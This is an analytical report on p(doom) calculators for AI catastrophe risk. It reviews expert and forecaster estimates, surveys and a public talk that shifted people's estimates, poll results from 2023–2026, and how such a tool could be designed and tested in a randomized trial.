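Heart-risk calculators take their weights from records of real heart attacks, so the weights don't depend on what the user believes. This can't be done for AI catastrophe because there are no past cases. When a calculator multiplies probabilities together and the user supplies all of them, the result depends only on the user's assumptions and the structure the designer chose.

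Risk accuracy makes little sense as a measure for these tools, because they calculate the risk from the person's own beliefs. Nobody could check calibration either, because extinction could happen only once and would leave no one to record it.

Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* objects to p(doom) for this reason. It accepts probabilities that people can check against outcomes over time, and agrees that researchers can measure related things, such as how often current safety methods fail. But it argues that a 15% chance of AI wiping out humanity is not a statement about the world, even though it sounds like one.

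Simulators are easier to test because many of their predictions have dates. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario with events up to early 2026. On quantitative measures, progress had been about 65% as fast as they had predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. The November surprise was another test, and the model did badly on it. Passing such tests would make a simulator's dates more credible but would not show whether the resulting AI would be dangerous.

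### Expert estimates as inputs

Users who don't trust their own guesses can use other people's. Globaia's interactive page *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)* shows researchers' odds of catastrophe alongside 26 ways people and AI might coexist and eight ways AI might take over. Robins used superforecasters' median estimates from a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in May and June 2026.

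| By | Superforecasters' median chance that AI causes a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.1% |
| 2050 | 0.88% |
| 2100 | 2.4% |

Robins adds that AI specialists and the general public gave substantially higher figures in the survey. The survey defined a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of humanity. That definition includes disasters humanity would survive but excludes a permanent loss of control in which few people die. Robins therefore averaged two estimates of different outcomes.

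In his first post he had cited 0.12% by 2100, from a 2023 study by the same institute. The difference does not show that superforecasters had become 20 times as worried, because the earlier figure came from a group that the researchers had recruited for its scepticism about AI risk. It also covered only extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a tiny world economy. That study would not have counted an AI takeover that left billions of people alive and prosperous.

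Good forecasters can also be wrong about AI. Robins points out that superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of achieving a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July of that year. Academics who work on AI give different forecasts depending on how researchers word the question. In a 2023 survey, their median date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task, but 2116 for machines being able to do every human job.

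### Finding where people disagree

In response to the charge that multiplying calculators only return the user's assumptions, their makers argue that the tools are useful because they show where people disagree. Two people who give estimates of 3% and 50% can argue for hours without learning why they differ. If both fill in the same steps, they can compare their answers step by step. The maker of the diagram calculator hopes that users will immediately find "the exact point of disagreement".

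The debate between Robins and Shapira gives this some support. Shapira's p(doom) was about 50%, and Robins started at about 3%. Of the steps they discussed, they differed most on whether intelligence leads to moral goodness, which Robins put at 30% and Shapira at 2%. But putting Shapira's 2% into the reconstructed version of Robins' model raises its result only from 37.5% to about 46%. Most of their disagreement was about the discount Robins had applied afterwards. Robins weakened the discount once they discussed it, and abandoned it a year later.

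Comparing steps works less well when people understand a step differently, and Carlsmith warns that this may be happening when two people disagree about one of his steps. Shapira asked whether AI could be aligned at all, while Robins separated alignment by default from alignment that takes deliberate effort. Shapira also cautions that his steps are not independent enough to strictly multiply their probabilities, and suspects that a realistic model would need 11,000 steps instead of 11.

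No published study appears to have tested any of these calculators or simulators on users, so it is unknown whether using one helps people understand the arguments better, changes the p(doom) they report a month later or changes what they do. It is also unknown whether two people who disagree learn more from comparing their steps than from an ordinary conversation of the same length.

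## What has moved people's estimates of AI catastrophe

Although p(doom) calculators remain untested, researchers have studied other ways of changing people's estimates, including short written arguments, a public talk and months of paid debate. Most people's estimates barely changed, though some newcomers to the subject changed theirs a lot. The way researchers asked for the estimate also affected the answers, which matters to anyone designing a calculator.

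### Short written arguments

In 2024 two contributors to AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, polled about 570 Americans on the main arguments that AI threatens humanity. The largest of the four rounds had 500 people. Each person estimated how likely it was that very advanced AI would make humanity extinct or substantially disempower it. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated from 1 to 5 how compelling it was, and gave a second estimate.

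In the largest round, 65% of people gave the same estimate twice, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The arguments about AI's dangers raised estimates by about 1.3 percentage points on average. That is small compared with the differences between people, whose estimates averaged 24% with a median of 11%.

In the first round, each argument came with counterarguments. Twenty-one people lowered their estimate, seven raised it and 12 did not change it. Many of those who lowered it still called the argument fairly compelling. Estimates rose overall only in rounds without the counterarguments.

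One of the eleven arguments was a control. The pollsters introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI could contribute a lot to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, although only two others did worse at raising estimates. Participants may have meant that it was a good argument about music, but a high rating is still poor evidence that an argument changes beliefs. For example, one participant rated an argument four out of five and cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

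The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates. Its text suggested that experts put the risk at around 5%, so anyone who started at 20% had a reason to lower their estimate.

The pollsters describe their work as small and scrappy, and they did not check it carefully for errors. With about 45 people per argument in the main round, the ranking could easily change if the poll were repeated. The second estimate came only minutes after the first, so the poll cannot show whether any change lasted.

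### Sliders, text boxes and buttons

Some people gave the pollsters their estimates by moving a slider, some by typing a number, and others by clicking a button showing a range, such as 5% to 25%.

Before they had read anything, people who answered with buttons gave substantially lower estimates than people who typed into an empty text box. The pollsters suggest that buttons for "less than 1%" and "1% to 5%" made low answers seem more acceptable.

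Slider users also changed their estimates more often than people using the other formats, in both directions. Much of this was probably noise, because it is hard to put a slider back in exactly the same place. A person who believes the risk is about 20% might leave the slider at 22% the first time and 18% the second, and the data would show a four-point fall. The same person would probably type "20" twice or click the same button twice.

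In a calculator that multiplies users' answers, the effect of the format could compound across steps. If one format led users to give answers a tenth lower at each of six steps, the final probability would be 47% lower (1 − 0.9⁶). The AI Impacts poll asked only for the overall probability, so it is unknown whether formats affect the separate steps this way.

### A talk at Harvard

An hour of talk and discussion moved people's estimates more than a paragraph of text did. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book event in March 2026. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

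About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power rose from 50% to 70%. The mean rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% did not change their answer.

The change in the median looks more dramatic because people chose from seven ranges and the researchers replaced each range with its midpoint. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which counts as a 20-point increase. A person who went from 59% to 61% would also count as a 20-point increase, while a person who went from 41% to 59% would count as no change.

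The change depended heavily on how much people already knew about the subject. The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing about it.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

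The As-If Machine also tended to have larger effects on people who knew less about the issue. But the groups at Harvard were small, and the "experts" who lowered their estimates were two people. The researchers asked people how familiar they were with the issue only after the event, when the talk could have affected how much people thought they had known.

This was a pre/post study, but regression to the mean probably doesn't explain the rise, because people's first estimates did not predict who changed. Social pressure could explain some of it. The survey was anonymous, but the audience had just spent an hour with Soares, who believes AI is likely to kill everyone, and they knew what he hoped to hear. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns on this risk, and he wrote the study with Kestin, who ran the discussion.

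The audience was also unusual, because they had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Their median estimate before the talk was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey. Part of that gap may come from the question's wording, because Kestin and Soares told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely without outside interference. Someone who expects governments to step in could answer 70% to that question and still have a much lower p(doom).

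The second survey came right after the event, and the effect may not last. Before the talk, people who knew the arguments well gave estimates similar to those of newcomers. If hearing the arguments permanently raised estimates by 12 points, the well-informed group should have arrived with higher ones. But the newcomers who chose to come may already have been unusually worried, which could hide such a difference.

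### Months of paid argument

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2026 survey that Robins used, tested a much longer form of persuasion in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and most of the rest were specialists in threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. From June to October they made forecasts, explained them and argued in teams, with prizes for accuracy and for persuading others.

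The superforecasters and AI specialists hardly persuaded each other. At the end, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, and the AI specialists' was 3%.

The institute tried again in 2023 with 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to the 0.12% that Robins cited. The worried group's estimate was 250 times as high as the sceptics' at the start and about 170 times as high at the end. Both groups also looked for events before 2030 that would bring their estimates together, but even the best one they found would probably have closed only a small part of the gap.

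This suggests that people may not settle their differences when a calculator shows them which step they disagree on. These participants had much more time than a calculator's users, were paid to think hard, and largely understood each other's reasons. But they already had settled views, unlike the newcomers at Harvard.

Both groups in the tournament underestimated short-term AI progress. On four measures that researchers could check by mid-2025, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of about 10%, and the AI specialists about 25%. One of those outcomes was the mathematics gold medal, to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the specialists 8.6%. Across all subjects, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people who did well on the short-term questions were neither more nor less worried about the long term.

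These mistakes do not seem to have made superforecasters much more worried. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would kill at least 10% of humanity by 2100 was 2.1% in the tournament and 2.4% in the 2026 survey, although different superforecasters may have answered the survey. They may think that rapid progress is weak evidence of whether AI will turn on people, or they may be slow to revise a view they have defended in detail. We can't tell which from the forecasts alone.

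### Messages meant to mobilise people

Warnings of extinction may be a poor way for a campaign to get people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and extinction was the weakest theme in every demographic group.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for why extinction ranked last among the messages. People avoid thinking about their own death. They also underestimate exponential growth, as savers do with compound returns, so a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself seems far-fetched. And they can't connect an AI takeover with anything they have lived through. The ranking is consistent with all three explanations but does not test any of them. Extinction could also have ranked last because people doubted the claim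 or couldn't see what they could do about it.

The paper's stated aim is to build public pressure for regulation, so it evaluates messages by how useful they are to a campaign. A message about children could mobilise more people than one about extinction, yet leave their p(doom) unchanged or make it less accurate.

More people were concerned about AI than acted on that concern. Trippenbach and colleagues note that around 60% of people in various polls were concerned about losing control of AI. But in their own June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, AI ranked below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that about 300 people joined a February 2026 march in London that the campaign group PauseAI described as the largest protest ever specifically about AI safety.

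### A number that reached millions

In September 2026, an estimate of the risk reached far more people than any study or campaign had. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His post on X drew more than 110 million views within days, according to Axios. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly backed him and put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10%.

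Most people who saw Hubinger's figure saw it without a calculation, but other news came out at almost the same time, so it is hard to tell what effect the number alone had. The event dates in this table are from SmarterArticles.

| Date in September 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announce a bill to ban superintelligence |
| 8 | Coxon resigns |
| 9 | Hubinger gives his estimate |
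| 11 | President Trump says he has no concerns about extinction |
| 12 | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for slower progress, and the heads of rival companies agree |
| 13–15 | Public First polls Americans for Politico |

The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports on the Politico poll of 2,064 people. Seventeen percent thought it almost certain that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate one, for a total of 63%.

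SmarterArticles concludes that the week "did move the numbers". It also cites a survey from October 2025 in which 53% of Americans thought AI was likely to destroy humanity. But a person who puts the risk at 20% could call it "moderate" in one poll and "not likely" in the other without changing their mind. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, used a third wording and found that 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. That is ten points higher than the other September poll, a gap as large as the supposed rise since 2025.

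### Polls that repeated the same question

Since 2023 the polling company YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will cause "the end of the human race on Earth". The table begins with YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) and includes the December 2024 survey reported by MarketingProfs. The last full result before the September posts comes from YouGov (2026).

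| Date of survey | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 43% |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 36% |
| 31 March to 2 April 2026 | 45% |

The share fell by ten points and recovered almost completely before Coxon resigned. Some of this movement is sampling error, which was plus or minus 3.8 points in the 2026 survey. YouGov also reported a rise between March and June 2025. A change of a few points after the September posts would therefore be within the usual range for this question.

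By September 2026 the answers had split along political lines. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals were concerned, up from 42% in 2023, while conservatives had gone from 45% to 44%. This comparison covers more than three years, so it cannot show how much of the rise, if any, followed the posts. It does suggest that people were responding to more than the evidence about AI, since conservatives lived through the same progress. The two groups may have followed different news or taken their lead from different politicians.

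Quinnipiac's polls allow a closer comparison, but on a broader question. In September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. So the warnings did not noticeably change people's overall view of AI, though someone could become more afraid of extinction while still expecting AI to help them in daily life.

Other measures had been moving differently before September. According to Pew Research Center (2026), 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, the same as in 2023. But Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March that 64% expected AI to do more harm than good in education, up from 54% a year earlier. Because some kinds of concern were already rising, a poll taken after the posts needs to be compared with the earlier trend on the same question.

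In Britain, YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* after the same week of warnings, but worry about AI's impact can include jobs as well as extinction. On 10 September, YouGov asked Britons whether AI ending all human life was a "realistic or unrealistic prospect". In an earlier YouGov survey, 75% were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity. The September question is much stricter, so a difference between the answers would not show that anyone had changed their mind.

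In 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and company leaders signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* reports that many more Britons then named AI as a top threat to human survival. But the share who expected human extinction in their lifetime was about the same as a year earlier, at 9% to 11%. The warnings may have changed which disaster people thought of first without making disaster seem more likely. ChatGPT had also come out between the two surveys, so the statement was not the only possible cause.

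Later that year, Britain hosted an AI safety summit that led to another round of alarming headlines. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reports that the risk to humanity's survival was the first thing AI brought to mind for 18% of Britons, essentially the same share as in a poll earlier in the year.

### Why the polls cannot isolate the number

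Even two perfectly timed polls with identical wording could not have measured the effect of Hubinger's figure, because nobody saw it in isolation. Hubinger is a senior employee at Anthropic, which is building the technology, and added that the company still had no plan for controlling superintelligence. People could have been alarmed by that admission, by Coxon's resignation or by how quickly rival executives agreed to slow down. Quinnipiac's report also mentions recent warnings about rogue AI agents. There was no comparison group either, since anyone in the country could have seen the news.

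The figure may also have raised some people's estimates and lowered others'. In the AI Impacts poll, the argument from expert opinion did worst, probably because the experts' estimate was lower than what many participants already believed. "More than 10%" would frighten someone who had assumed one in a million but reassure someone who had assumed 50%. If these shifts cancelled out, a poll would show no change even though the figure had affected many people.

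None of these polls asked for a percentage, so they can't show whether people's estimates moved towards 10%. They also can't show whether people believed the figure. In the Politico poll, about half of respondents thought AI leaders who warn of extinction are sincere, while 26% saw the warnings as marketing.

Small changes in a survey do not always change people's answers. In 2023 YouGov repeated its question about the end of the human race after removing two things from the survey: the assumption that AI could end humanity, and an earlier question that might have made people think negatively about AI. The results were almost identical, with 46% at least somewhat concerned. The answer options seem to matter more than the surrounding questions, at least in these examples.

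### Views on slowing or stopping AI

The answer options also affected how many people appeared to want a pause. In the Politico poll, 48% agreed that AI was "good enough" and that companies should pause development, while 31% wanted development to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% chose to stop developing powerful AI until experts can evaluate its safety, while 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Some of the people who chose a pause in the Politico poll would probably have chosen a slowdown if it had been an option.

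Political differences were smaller on whether to support a pause than on whether the risks of AI are very serious. Among 2024 voters, 58% of those who chose Kamala Harris and 44% of those who chose Trump supported a pause. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a survey of 18 to 21 September, reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks very serious.

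Support for regulation was high both before and after the posts. In YouGov's survey five months before Coxon resigned, 75% of respondents wanted more regulation of AI. In the later Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

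## How a tool for AI catastrophe estimates could be designed and tested

A tool that takes someone's views on AI and returns a probability of catastrophe, or p(doom), could help them understand an argument, keep their probabilities consistent, find out where they disagree with someone else, or decide to act. Designers need to choose a goal first, because a tool can succeed at one and fail at another. For example, a user who understands the argument for the first time and drops from 40% to 5% has learned something, but may now be less likely to act.

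| Goal | Evidence of success |
|---|---|
| Understanding | The user can explain the steps of the argument and say what would weaken it |
| Consistency | The user's overall estimate fits their answers to the separate steps |
| Locating disagreement | Two users separately name the same step as their main difference |
| Action | Records show that users do something more often than a comparison group |

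A higher or lower p(doom) doesn't appear in the table because nobody knows which direction is an improvement.

### Measures when nobody knows the right answer

Since a p(doom) calculator works from the user's own answers, comparing its result with what the user believes would measure only consistency, not accuracy.

Consistency is still worth measuring. Suppose Tom puts his p(doom) at 30%, then answers Carlsmith's six questions with 80%, 80%, 50%, 50%, 50% and 90%, which multiply to 7.2%. These estimates can be consistent, because the six steps describe only one path to catastrophe and Tom may think that others account for the remaining 22.8 percentage points. The tool should ask him whether he does. An overall estimate of 3%, however, would contradict his six answers, because the total risk can't be lower than the risk from one path. Robins' first published answer was inconsistent in this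 way.

The easiest way for Tom to become consistent is to copy the product shown on the screen. Researchers should therefore ask him all the questions again weeks later, without showing him the product. Even then, consistency would be weak evidence of good estimates, because someone who answers 0% to every question would also be consistent.

Forecasts that resolve within a year or two can be checked against what happened. A common scoring rule squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower scores are better. If an event happens, a forecast of 80% scores 0.2², or 0.04, and a forecast of 20% scores 0.8², or 0.64. A simulator that teaches people how AI progress works should improve their scores.

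Better scores on short-term forecasts would not show that anyone's p(doom) had improved, since short-term accuracy in the 2022 tournament was unrelated to views on long-term risk. Scores can also take a long time to collect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports that after three years, only 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. On those, individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that assumed either no change or a continuation of the current trend. A trial would therefore need to check whether users had learned to do more than extrapolate trends.

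Researchers can also test whether users remember what the model assumes. For example, someone who has used Carlsmith's six steps should know that the estimate covers only the period up to 2070. Researchers can mark such questions easily and repeat them months later, but a user could remember the assumptions without following the argument.

A tool for locating disagreement could follow the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project with participants who were worried or sceptical about AI risk. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) reports that both groups expected AI to outperform humans at almost all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried. But the sceptics' median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the worried group's was 2045. A calculator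 that covered only whether powerful AI would arrive by 2100 would not have shown this difference.

Locating a disagreement is a separate goal from settling it, which the project largely failed to do.

### Asking for the user's estimate first

People may learn more from a number if they have to guess it first. Kim, Reinecke and Hullman (2017), in *Explaining the Gap*, tested this with figures on how Americans of different ethnicities and incomes voted in 2008. Some participants guessed part of the data, then saw their guesses on a chart beside the real figures. After a three-minute puzzle, everyone tried to recall the percentages.

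| What people did with the chart | Reduction in average recall error, compared with only looking at it |
|---|---|
| Guessed | 2.3 percentage points |
| Guessed and received feedback on their error | 3.5 |
| Wrote an explanation of the data, without guessing | 3.5 |
| Guessed and explained the gap | 4.1 |

The differences between these four methods could be due to chance. Guessing had no detectable benefit when people received the figures as text. With an unfamiliar medical dataset, guessing helped only when combined with feedback or an explanation. The guesses also seem to have affected what people remembered, because about 76% of the recalled values were wrong in the same direction as the person's guess.

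A p(doom) tool could show Tom's 30% beside his 7.2% and ask him to explain the gap in a sentence, though it has no true figure to show him. This might help him remember the argument without making him more or less worried, which isn't a drawback if the aim is to inform people. *Visual Belief Elicitation Reduces the Incidence of False Discovery* (2023) cites an earlier study of stories told with charts, in which asking people for their beliefs and giving them feedback had no significant effect on their attitudes.

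### Default values and anchoring

If a user leaves six sliders at a default of 50%, the tool returns a p(doom) of 1.6%. With a default of 80%, it returns 26%. The retirement trial that varied the default return could not confirm an effect on saving, but a bad default would distort a p(doom) calculator's result more because that result depends entirely on such inputs.

*Where Should I Start?* reports four survey experiments on how a slider's starting position affects answers. On scales from 0 to 100, significantly more people answered 25, 50, 75 or 100 when the slider began there. Scales with 7 or 21 points showed no consistent effect, but a 21-point scale moves in steps of five percentage points, so it can't distinguish a risk of 1% from one of 0.1%. Hiding the handle until the user clicks avoids a default answer, but it led to more skipped questions on the 0-to-100 scale.

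An empty text box is probably the safest way to collect estimates, since buttons and sliders each had problems in the AI Impacts poll. The tool could accept "1 in 1,000" as well as "0.1%". It could also let users skip a question they have no view on, as long as it then showed no total.

Other people's estimates can act as anchors too. In *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, Schley and Weingarten combined 2,601 results and found a large average effect of about 0.8 SD. The effect appeared to be smaller when the anchor was random or when people had an incentive to be accurate. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, an experiment with 1,968 people, tested such conditions more directly and found that neither incentives nor a page break between the anchor and the question made much difference. The effect was larger for more extreme anchors and smaller for anchors that seemed less informative.

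Putting expert estimates on an earlier page is therefore unlikely to prevent anchoring. It would be better to collect the user's answers first, then show the experts' figures and let the user revise. Keeping both sets of answers would show how much users changed their estimates after seeing the experts' figures. Such changes can be reasonable, since the experts have studied the question.

### Ranges and single figures

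Carlsmith's low and high inputs gave results from about 1% to 40%. A designer might worry that showing such a range would make users distrust the tool. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested whether communicating uncertainty about official statistics reduces trust. In their first experiment, 1,122 people read a figure such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Some also saw a minimum and maximum, and others read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

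| Average trust score | Figure alone | Figure and range | Figure and doubt in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

Across four experiments, giving a range with a number lowered trust in the number by 0.15 SD, while expressing the uncertainty in words lowered it by 0.55 SD. The range had almost no effect on trust in the source. Van der Bles and colleagues also detected no loss of trust among 1,531 readers of a BBC News article, some of whom saw an unemployment rate of 3.9% with a range from 3.7% to 4.1%.

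A tool that shows a range may need to show the central figure too. In another experiment, people read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000. They trusted this about as much as the single figure, but trusted the range alone less.

All these figures describe the present or the recent past, and forecasts may be different. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023) cites a study in which people expressed less trust in scientists after seeing predicted COVID-19 deaths as a range instead of a single number. That result seems unusual. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, pooled 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust, and 23 of the studies had no significant result.

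A range for p(doom) reflects only how far someone's guesses might move, unlike a margin of error for unemployment, which statisticians can calculate from the size of a survey. *Effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* (2022) notes that little is known about how people respond to uncertainty that is subjective and hard to quantify.

Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, found that expert disagreement made attitudes slightly less favourable (by 0.12 SD) but did not affect credibility. Showing disagreement in a p(doom) tool may therefore have a small drawback, but hiding it would leave out one of the most important facts about the subject.

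Admitting uncertainty could also protect trust in a tool when its forecast changes, as the AI Futures Model's did several times in 2026. In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues had 800 people read an invented announcement that a new COVID-19 vaccine was not linked to heart inflammation. Communicating uncertainty at the start protected against a loss of trust when the finding later changed.

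### Whether to offer a next step

No published study appears to have tested whether a p(doom) tool should suggest actions its users could take. Evidence from other fields favours including them, since general health warnings worked better when they also made people more confident that they could do something useful.

A p(doom) of 10% doesn't determine what someone should do. Linking to a protest group promotes a response that doesn't follow from the estimate, since two people with the same estimate can disagree about whether a pause would help. A tool meant to inform could instead show the best objection to the user's answer, or a forecasting question that resolves next year. It could also link to a form for writing to a legislator, with no position filled in.

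### Advocacy presented as measurement

The designer of a p(doom) calculator chooses its steps, its definition of catastrophe and its examples. If the designer makes those choices to raise concern, the calculator is a form of advocacy. But a result such as "your p(doom) is 31%" looks like a measurement, so users may not realize that the designer wants to persuade them, as they would if they were reading a campaign leaflet.

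Letting users edit every assumption reduces the problem. A sceptic can enter 1% and get a low answer, which a leaflet doesn't allow, and critics can inspect the calculation. But this only helps people who use the controls, and few users of the Chilean pension kiosks or the German opioid simulation did. Users also can't answer a question that the designer left out. And people who entered the numbers themselves may trust the answer more than they should, because it feels like their own conclusion.

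Stating uncertainty can put the aims of informing and persuading people in conflict. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* (2025) reports trials in Norway and the United States on whether wearing glasses protects against COVID-19. People who learned how uncertain the evidence was said they were less likely to wear glasses during a surge in cases. Someone who wanted to inform people would have to include that information, even though a campaigner would have a reason to omit it.

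Designers could reduce suspicion by having sceptics and worried people write the questions together, and by saying who paid for the tool. They could also announce before launch which results would count as success. If they would keep a feature that improved understanding but lowered concern, they can reasonably claim to be informing people. A campaign can still build a persuasive calculator if it labels the tool as campaign material.

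### A trial with three groups

A trial could recruit members of the public through a survey panel rather than through an AI safety website, whose visitors would be self-selected. Participants would first give their p(doom). Researchers would then randomly assign each person to one of three groups for 15 minutes.

| Group | What people see |
|---|---|
| Interactive tool | Explanations of six steps, boxes for their own probabilities, and a result that changes with their answers |
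| Static pages | The same explanations, with worked examples for low, middle and high probabilities |
| Unrelated tool | A retirement calculator that takes about as long |

Comparing the static pages with the unrelated tool would show the effect of the content. Comparing the interactive tool with the static pages would show what people gain from entering and changing their own answers. The trial of En-ROADS against screenshots made only the second kind of comparison. If the static pages worked as well as the interactive tool, designers could publish an article instead.

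As the main outcome, the researchers would test whether participants understand the model three months later, including what it assumes and which changes would lower its result. They would also measure consistency and ask for p(doom) again. To record a behaviour, they could send all three groups the same email with a form for writing to a legislator, then count who sends a message on either side of the debate. Because the email would be the same, it couldn't explain a difference between the groups.

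The trial would have to be large, because the tool's effects are likely to be small. If people's estimates have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, an effect of 0.1 SD is 2.5 points. The arguments in the AI Impacts poll moved estimates by only about 1.3 points, about half that.

The required number follows from the standard error, which is how much the difference between two groups would typically vary by chance. With *n* people in each group and outcomes measured in SDs, it is √(2/*n*). At the usual 5% significance level, a difference has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For an 80% chance of reaching that threshold (80% power), the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.80 in total. For a difference of 0.1 SD:

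0.1 = 2.80 × √(2/*n*)

*n* = 2 × 2.80² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 1,570

| True difference | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.5 SD | 63 |
| 0.2 SD | 393 |
| 0.1 SD | 1,570 |
| 0.05 SD | 6,280 |

The final survey would need answers from 4,710 people, 1,570 in each of three groups. The Australian heart age trial lost about 31% of its participants in four weeks, and the Finnish genetic trial lost 62% in about 80 days. At those rates, the researchers would have to recruit about 6,800 or 12,400 people. Recruiting more people would not remove the bias if one version made more of them quit, so the researchers would also have to report dropouts for each group.

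The email results would include everyone assigned to a group because they don't depend on the survey. If 5% of the group given the unrelated tool wrote to a legislator, detecting a rise to 7% would take about 2,210 people per group. The smaller recruitment target would provide slightly more than that.
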